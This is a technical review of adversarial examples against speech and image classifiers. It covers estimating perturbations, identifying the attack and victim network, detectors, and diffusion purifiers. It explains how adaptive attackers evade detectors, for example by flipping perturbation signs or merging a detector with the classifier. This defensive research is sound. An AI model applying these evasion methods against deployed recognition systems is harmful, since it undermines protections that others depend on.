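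For unknown attacks, the estimate gave a much lower error than the true perturbation, 9.06% against 17.04%. Joshi's group suspect that the error is lower because the estimator does badly on attacks that were not in its training data. Its faulty residuals would then look different from those of known attacks, making the unknown attacks easier to recognise as new.

The 9.06% error also applies only if another system has already removed all clean speech. With clean speech included, the error rises to 37.99%, because Carlini-Wagner attacks are easily confused with clean speech.

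AdvEst can also test whether two recordings contain the same kind of attack, which could help an analyst link incidents. Its equal error rate was 5.14% for known attacks and 29.01% for unknown ones.

#### The 2024 follow-up

Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, trained a recogniser on x' for eight kinds of attack, and it was right in 86.48% of cases. They left out the estimator to compare recogniser designs without its influence, so this result doesn't show what an estimate would add. PGD with an L2 limit was again the hardest attack to recognise, with 42.1% correct, and the recogniser mostly confused it with the L1 version.

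The same group used estimated perturbations to decide whether a recording had been attacked. The equal error rate was 6.34% for attacks on one victim network and 8.89% on a smaller dataset with four victim networks. When they left the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner out of the recogniser's training data, the error rate for telling that attack from clean speech was 14.68%. When they left out FGSM instead, it was 4.46%. How well a system detects an attack it wasn't trained on therefore depends on the attack.

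### Which network did the attacker use?

A perturbation also contains traces of the network that the attacker used to compute it. In the 2024 speech study, a recogniser correctly identified which of four networks was the victim in 72.28% of cases. It was right for 92.0% of attacks on ECAPA-TDNN but only 54.7% of those on ResNet34, which it often confused with two variants of the same design.

For images, *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* describes a similar test with 135 victim networks, which combine five architectures with three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). The recogniser has to infer these properties from the attack. A DnCNN denoiser estimates the perturbation, and the denoiser and recogniser then train together, so the recognition loss influences the estimate, as it does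 in REDRL.

The table shows accuracy averaged over filter size, activation function and sparsity for ResNet9 networks on CIFAR-10. Guessing would be right a third of the time. NES, like Square, only queries the victim network.

| Attack | x' | Estimate | True δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| PGD, L2 | 53.42% | 82.58% | 99.64% |
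| Carlini-Wagner | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| NES | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square, L-infinity | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

The Square attack searches at random instead of following the network's gradient, so its perturbations contain little information about the network. Even the true δ gives only 44.37%, so a better estimator could hardly help. For Carlini-Wagner, the true δ gives 96.66%, so most of the remaining difficulty is in estimating it.

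The effect of size is clearest for PGD attacks with an L2 limit on ResNet18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet. The second column shows the budget spread evenly over all 12,288 values of an image.

| L2 budget | Change per value, in grey levels | x' | Estimate | True δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 35.55% | 35.68% | 99.68% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 35.52% | 54.56% | 99.71% |
| 0.75 | 1.73 | 35.56% | 81.33% | 99.71% |
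| 1 | 2.30 | 43.48% | 88.81% | 99.64% |

Without the photograph, even the smallest perturbation is enough to identify the network's properties almost perfectly, because a network can amplify a faint pattern that nothing covers. At a budget of 0.25, however, the estimate works no better than x', and both give accuracy close to chance. At four times that budget, the estimate recovers most of the lost accuracy.

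These scores are for attacks of the types used in training. Recognisers did worse on other types, though training on one attack helped with others that had the same kind of norm limit. Training on a mixture of four attacks improved the results for every type except Square. Recognisers also had difficulty telling apart networks whose attacks transferred easily to one another, which limits what an analyst can learn from an attack that works against many networks.

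### An exact perturbation can still fit several attackers

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, consider an easier case, in which the defender knows both the clean input and the perturbation. They describe an attacker by what the attacker believes about the classifier, which changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker wants to achieve. For linear classifiers, they prove that any perturbation is compatible with many combinations of these. Even if the defender fixes two of the three, some choice of the third makes the observed perturbation the attacker's best option.

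For example, suppose an attacker raises one pixel by 0.2 and another by 0.1. The attacker may believe that the first pixel has twice the weight of the second, and face a limit that counts squared changes to both pixels equally. Another attacker may believe that the weights are equal, but face a limit that counts squared changes to the second pixel double. If the limits are the right size, both attackers choose exactly these changes.

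The experiments gave the same result. SHERLOC searches for an attacker that would produce the observed perturbations, and for linear classifiers it usually found one that reproduced them almost perfectly. On real data, though, the inferred capabilities were often further from the truth than the initial guess. Attacks on polynomial classifiers provide more information about the attacker, because the gradients of these classifiers change from one input to another. In artificial tests with up to 16 input values, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's capabilities and objective almost exactly. The attacker's beliefs about the classifier were harder to infer, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly helped.

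These models are small and simple, and the result does not transfer directly to deep networks. But it shows that the high recognition scores assume the attacker is on the recogniser's fixed list of answers. The recogniser then only has to find the best match on that list, which may not include a real attacker.

### How accurate must the estimate be?

A recogniser can identify an attack from an estimate of the perturbation that is too inaccurate to subtract from the input. Suppose FGSM changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by one grey level under a small budget or two under a larger one, and the reconstruction of the clean photograph has an unrelated RMS error of four levels. The residual, which is the attacked photograph minus the reconstruction, is then a worse estimate of the perturbation than zero under either budget. But its average squared value is 4² + 1² = 17 for the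 smaller budget and 4² + 2² = 20 for the larger. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, chance typically moves this average over 150,528 values by less than 0.1, so a recogniser could tell the two budgets apart almost every time from the average alone.

This works only if the reconstruction is equally accurate on every photograph. If the RMS error varies between three and five levels, the averages overlap.

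| FGSM budget, in grey levels | Average squared residual |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 26 |
| 2 | 13 to 29 |
| 4 | 25 to 41 |
| 8 | 73 to 89 |

Budgets of one and two levels are now nearly indistinguishable by this measure, while a budget of eight still stands out. Nicholson and Emanuele's recogniser also made most of its mistakes at small budgets. A trained network can use patterns as well as size, but it still has to find those patterns among reconstruction errors that vary between photographs.

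A high recognition score therefore shows that the estimate preserves some property that differs between the attacks on the list. AdvEst's recogniser was trained on δ and tested on δ̂, so its score also shows that the property comes from the true perturbation. Neither result shows how far δ̂ is from δ. The researchers who trained these recognisers all had the true perturbations and could have measured that distance directly, but their main results are recognition scores.

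## Detecting or removing a perturbation without recovering it

A detector only has to decide whether the whole picture is attacked or clean, so it can combine weak evidence from every pixel. Suppose an attack changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 2/255, and the analyst's reconstruction has an RMS error of 4/255, as in earlier examples. The change at any single value is half the RMS error, too small to reveal an attack, and the residual is a poor estimate of δ. But if the errors are independent, their sum over n values grows only as √n, while the effect of the attack grows as n.

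An analyst who knows δ, perhaps because it is a universal perturbation, can multiply each entry of the residual by the matching entry of δ and add up the products. With values measured in grey levels, this sum averages 0 for a clean photograph and 4n for an attacked one, with a standard deviation of 8√n. An analyst who doesn't know δ can instead add up the squares of the residual's entries. This sum, the residual's energy, averages 16n for a clean photograph and 20n for an attacked one, with a standard deviation of about 16√(2n).

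The table gives the gap between the clean and attacked totals in standard deviations. The last column is for a 32-by-32 colour image.

| Test | Gap | 150,528 values | 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known δ | √n/2 | 194 | 28 |
| Total energy | √n/(4√2) | 69 | 10 |

Even a gap of 10 would make mistakes extremely rare.

### Why the energy test fails on real photographs

The attack raises the residual's energy by only 25%. Reconstruction accuracy varies between photographs, which can easily hide an increase that small and also makes small budgets hard to tell apart. Suppose the average squared residual of clean photographs has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, so about two thirds of them have RMS errors between 3.5 and 4.5 levels. The attack then raises the average by one standard deviation instead of 69, and a threshold that flags 5% of clean photographs would catch only about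 26% of attacked ones. Larger images would not help, because the variation is between photographs.

The errors within a photograph are not independent either. A denoiser that blurs an edge makes similar errors all along it. If errors came in blocks of 100 equal values, the gap for the energy test would fall from 69 to about 7, even if all photographs were equally hard to reconstruct.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that predict future video frames before choosing an action. It measures detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked input a higher score than a random clean one. Simple measures of size, such as the RMS value, had an AUC of about 0.5, the level expected by chance. A score computed with the model's own denoiser had an AUC of 0.89 at the smallest budget and 1.00 at two larger ones.

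### Unusual patterns in neighbouring pixels

Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, also looks for small changes to an unknown original. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed using its methods to detect adversarial perturbations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods on ImageNet photographs in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018).

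These methods measure differences between neighbouring pixels. Three pixels in a clear sky might have values of 120, 120 and 121, giving differences of 0 and −1. If an attack changes the values to 121, 119 and 122, the differences become 2 and −3, a reversal that smooth skies rarely contain. SPAM measures how often each difference follows particular others, in eight directions, and summarises the picture in 686 numbers. SRM predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and produces 34,671 numbers. Liu's group also enhanced both methods by giving more weight to the pixels an attack is most likely to change. A group of simple linear classifiers then classifies the picture as clean or attacked.

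The table gives the percentage of attacked photographs that each method caught.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 94.3 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| DeepFool | 84.8 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 67.8 | 90.9 | 93.4 |

Detection at 2/255 is impressive, since few reconstructions are accurate enough to give a useful estimate of δ at that budget. But Liu and colleagues tested each detector on the attack it was trained to detect. For practical use, they suggest running a series of detectors, one for each common attack, but the false alarms would add up. The enhanced SRM detectors for FGSM and its iterative version at 2/255, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner could together flag up to about 17% of clean photographs.

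The methods did worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Liu's group attribute to the images' small size. Their explanation fits the pooling calculation, in which smaller images give a smaller gap.

### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who knows about the energy test can defeat it by changing a small share of the perturbation's signs. The attacker has the clean photograph and can run the analyst's denoiser on it to find the clean residual. Wherever δ has the opposite sign to a large entry of that residual, it lowers the energy. If the errors follow a bell curve and adding δ doesn't alter them, the attacker can start from an FGSM perturbation of two levels and restore the clean energy by flipping about 6% of its signs, where the residual is largest. The new perturbation keeps 87% of the original's effect on a weighted sum whose weights all have the same size.

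Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how widely this kind of evasion works. They tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it was trained but had no access to it. The third attacker trains a similar detector, attacks it, and hopes the attack also works on the original.

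One of the ten detectors was a classifier with an extra label for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded every time, and the average L2 length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, two detectors of this general kind had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of them.

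When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can combine it with the classifier into one system. Carlini and Wagner gave this system an "adversarial" label with the score

(1 + D(x')) × the highest ordinary score,

where the detector's score D is positive for images it considers attacked. The new label wins only if D is positive, so an ordinary attack that aims at any other label fools both networks at once. This also succeeded every time on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, evading the two detectors made the perturbations less than 5% longer.

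Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection against an attacker with full knowledge, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. They also found that the choice of loss function was critical, since an obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks don't apply directly to their method because it isn't a neural network, and they leave the design of a suitable attack as an open problem. This is weak protection, because an attacker could train a neural network to imitate the detector and then attack the imitation, much as Carlini and Wagner's third attacker does.

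### Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every perturbation of size ε can serve to build a classifier that withstands every perturbation of size ε/2. Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject its input. It is robust on a photograph x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier, which can't reject anything, works in two steps:

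1. Run the detector on the received image x'. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x', search the images within ε/2 of x' for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose that x' is within ε/2 of x. The search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x', and so within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The classifier's answer is therefore correct. For example, a detector robust to perturbations of 8/255 gives a classifier robust to perturbations of 4/255.

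Tramèr also proved the reverse, although the resulting detector may reject more clean images. Letting a system reject images therefore doubles the size of the perturbations it can withstand, but doesn't remove the underlying difficulty.

The theorem matters because its construction needs no new training data. The resulting classifier isn't practical, since step 2 could take an enormous amount of computing. Tramèr cites evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing does, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether an unlimited search would help. The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the area of an adversarial patch doesn't obey it.

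The theorem is about the worst perturbation within the budget, so a detector can catch every attack in common use without its success implying anything about robust classification. The theorem doesn't conflict with the gap of 194 standard deviations because that gap applies to a single δ that the analyst knows beforehand.

Tramèr used the result to check the claims made about 14 published detectors. The table shows four examples, with the best classifier known at the time for comparison.

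| Images and budget | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of these detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. Detection and classification match closely when robustness is mathematically proven. On CIFAR-10, for example, one detector has a proven accuracy of 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

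### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the picture and measure how uncertain the classifier becomes at each position. Covering part of a clean picture usually has little effect on the classifier's output, while covering part of an attacked picture often removes the wrong label or greatly reduces the classifier's confidence in it. On CIFAR-10 with nine standard attacks, a detector based on this difference was more than 62% accurate in most cases and reached 96.5%. The lower figure is not far above the 50% that guessing would give on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

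In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a detector specifically for adaptive attacks. They add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, the verifier learns to give the correct label to images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier itself. The system then rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label a probability below a threshold. At that threshold, it also rejects about 5% of clean images.

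The researchers then attacked the classifier and verifier together. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains somewhat larger photographs of objects.

| Images | AUC, PGD at 8/255 | PGD attacks missed | Attacks missed, L2 limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The percentages include only attacks that had fooled the classifier, so they are not directly comparable with Tramèr's accuracies. Two other L-infinity attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, gave almost the same results as PGD. The L2 attack was much harder to detect on the two datasets of small images. The same L2 limit allows larger changes per value in a smaller image, which may explain the better result on STL-10.

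#### Pooling over several images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images together by comparing the classifier's internal responses to the batch with its responses to known clean images. It measures how widely the responses spread across the batch and how each image's responses vary when random noise is added to it. It sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling images between the two groups and recomputing the result, which limits false alarms to 5%.

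The test detected essentially every batch of only 10 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 4/255. An adaptive attack lowered the detection rate to 81.8%, but increasing the batch to 20 images raised it to 99.8%. The spread alone was easy to manipulate, and its detection rate with 10 images fell from 100% to 18.6%.

These batches contained only attacked images. With ordinary PGD, the test detected 90% of batches of 50 when two fifths of the images were attacked, and 35% when one fifth were. A positive result also doesn't identify which images the attacker changed. Zhou and colleagues note that the test checks for any difference from the clean collection, so a harmless change in the kind of images it receives can also trigger it.

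Detectors that use a classifier's internal responses are also tied to that classifier, a problem that *GraphRectify* (2026) addresses by transferring detectors between networks.

In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, an adaptive attacker could avoid detection by the denoiser's score only by giving up most of the attack's effect. But the detector's designers wrote the adaptive attack themselves, as in *USAD*. Carlini and Wagner's experience with loss functions suggests waiting for other people's attacks before relying on either result.

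### Purifiers that compare features

An early approach to purification trains a denoiser to restore a network's internal responses, or features, as well as pixels. In 2020, Naseer, Khan and colleagues, in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, trained such a purifier on perturbations that changed the features of a VGG network as much as possible. This requires no labels, and the trained purifier can protect other classifiers without further training. It minimises

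L_feature + 0.01 L_pixel + 0.005 L_adversarial.

The feature and pixel losses work much like REDRL's. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, as in AdvEst, and trains the purifier to restore fine texture. The purifier, like REDRL's network, has no direct connection from input to output.

The purifier reduced the success rate of one strong attack to 31.9%, compared with about 80% against earlier defences. The attacker computed the perturbations on other networks, without using the purifier, so this is weak evidence of how well the purifier would resist adaptive attacks. It is even weaker evidence that the purifier recovers δ, because many different images produce nearly the same features. If the purifier replaces one patch of grass with another, the feature loss may hardly change, but the difference between the patches becomes part of the residual.

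### Covering the perturbation with noise

Before a diffusion purifier removes noise from an image, it adds enough, in the description of *Purify++* (2023), to "inundate" the perturbation. This first stage produces

x_t = √a · x' + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t rises.

The noise hides δ at each pixel without erasing it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 40 grey levels and the perturbation is 8/255, a test designed using δ could still find it at 11 standard deviations in a 32-by-32 image. Adding noise alone therefore needn't stop a classifier from responding to the attack. The diffusion model has to replace the fine structure of the noisy image with its own, which removes part of the attack along with part of the photograph.

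Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the photograph. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that longer diffusion made reconstructions less accurate and lowered accuracy on clean images, and that a moderate length gave the best accuracy under attack.

As before, let k be the share of δ that the reconstruction keeps. The rest of its error now has two parts, the lost detail l and the invented detail v, so the residual is

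x' − x̂ = (1 − k)δ + l − v.

Suppose a purifier removes all of an 8/255 perturbation from a picture of a meadow, but also replaces some grass texture, with an RMS value of 6 grey levels, with equally strong, unrelated texture. The classifier still labels the picture a meadow, but the reconstruction has an RMS error of 6√2, or about 8.5 levels, slightly more than the attacker's change. Leaving the grass blurred would have given an error of 6 levels, so inventing plausible texture makes the picture look more natural but the estimate of δ less accurate.

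Yuezhang and Wei found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images increased their L2 distance from the originals and also raised the largest change to any value from 8 grey levels to about 81 on average. Structural similarity to the originals, which is 1 for identical images and is meant to reflect what people see, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Yet purification made the attacked collection as a whole statistically more like the clean one, even though the individual images became less like their originals.

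### How much protection remains

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2022. Later studies used stronger attacks and estimated its accuracy at 46.84% and 45.83%, and another found 16.8% when the attacker also controlled for the purifier's randomness. These figures are now dated, but researchers still disagree about the randomness.

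The purifier usually draws different random numbers from the ones an attacker used to test a perturbation. Attackers therefore normally average the gradients over many sets of random numbers. Yuezhang and Wei also tested the extreme case where the attacker knows the exact numbers the purifier will use. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly after purification.

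| Images and budget | No attack | Ordinary attack | Averaged gradients | Known random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.2 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

Yuezhang and Wei regard the last column as the real protection and the rest as the result of attacks that perturb the input in the wrong direction. Perturbations computed with averaged gradients had an average correlation of only 0.17 with those computed for the actual random numbers. A defender who keeps the random numbers secret benefits from this mismatch, so 59.3% is a fairer estimate for the averaged attack in practice, but an attacker with a better method could lower it without knowing the numbers. The ImageNet attacks also used approximate gradients for the purifier, so exact gradients might lower those figures further. FlowPure's near-total failure under an adaptive attack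 is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

When the random numbers are known, the remaining protection depends on how strongly the purifier shrinks differences between nearby images. Yuezhang and Wei added small random perturbations to clean images and measured how much of the perturbations' length remained after purification.

| Noise steps, CIFAR-10 | Length that survives | Accuracy with known random numbers |
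|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

The surviving perturbation is the difference between the purified attacked image and the purified clean image, which the researchers call the anchor point. If the classifier labels the anchor point correctly and the surviving perturbation is small enough, it also labels the attacked image correctly. This holds even if the anchor point is far from the clean photograph. Label rectification succeeds for a similar reason, because it also needs only a point on the correct side of the decision boundary.

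An analyst could try to improve the residual by purifying the same image many times and averaging the results, because detail that the model adds at random would partly cancel. A rough estimate of the benefit comes from the standard purifier, whose movements with different random numbers had an average correlation of 0.22. The average of many movements would therefore have about √0.22, or 47%, of the length of a single movement. If the reconstruction error is unrelated to δ, the cosine between the residual and δ would rise from 0.28 to about 0.60, and the L2 error would fall from 3.64 to about 1.4. Assuming no perturbation gives a smaller error, 1.08.
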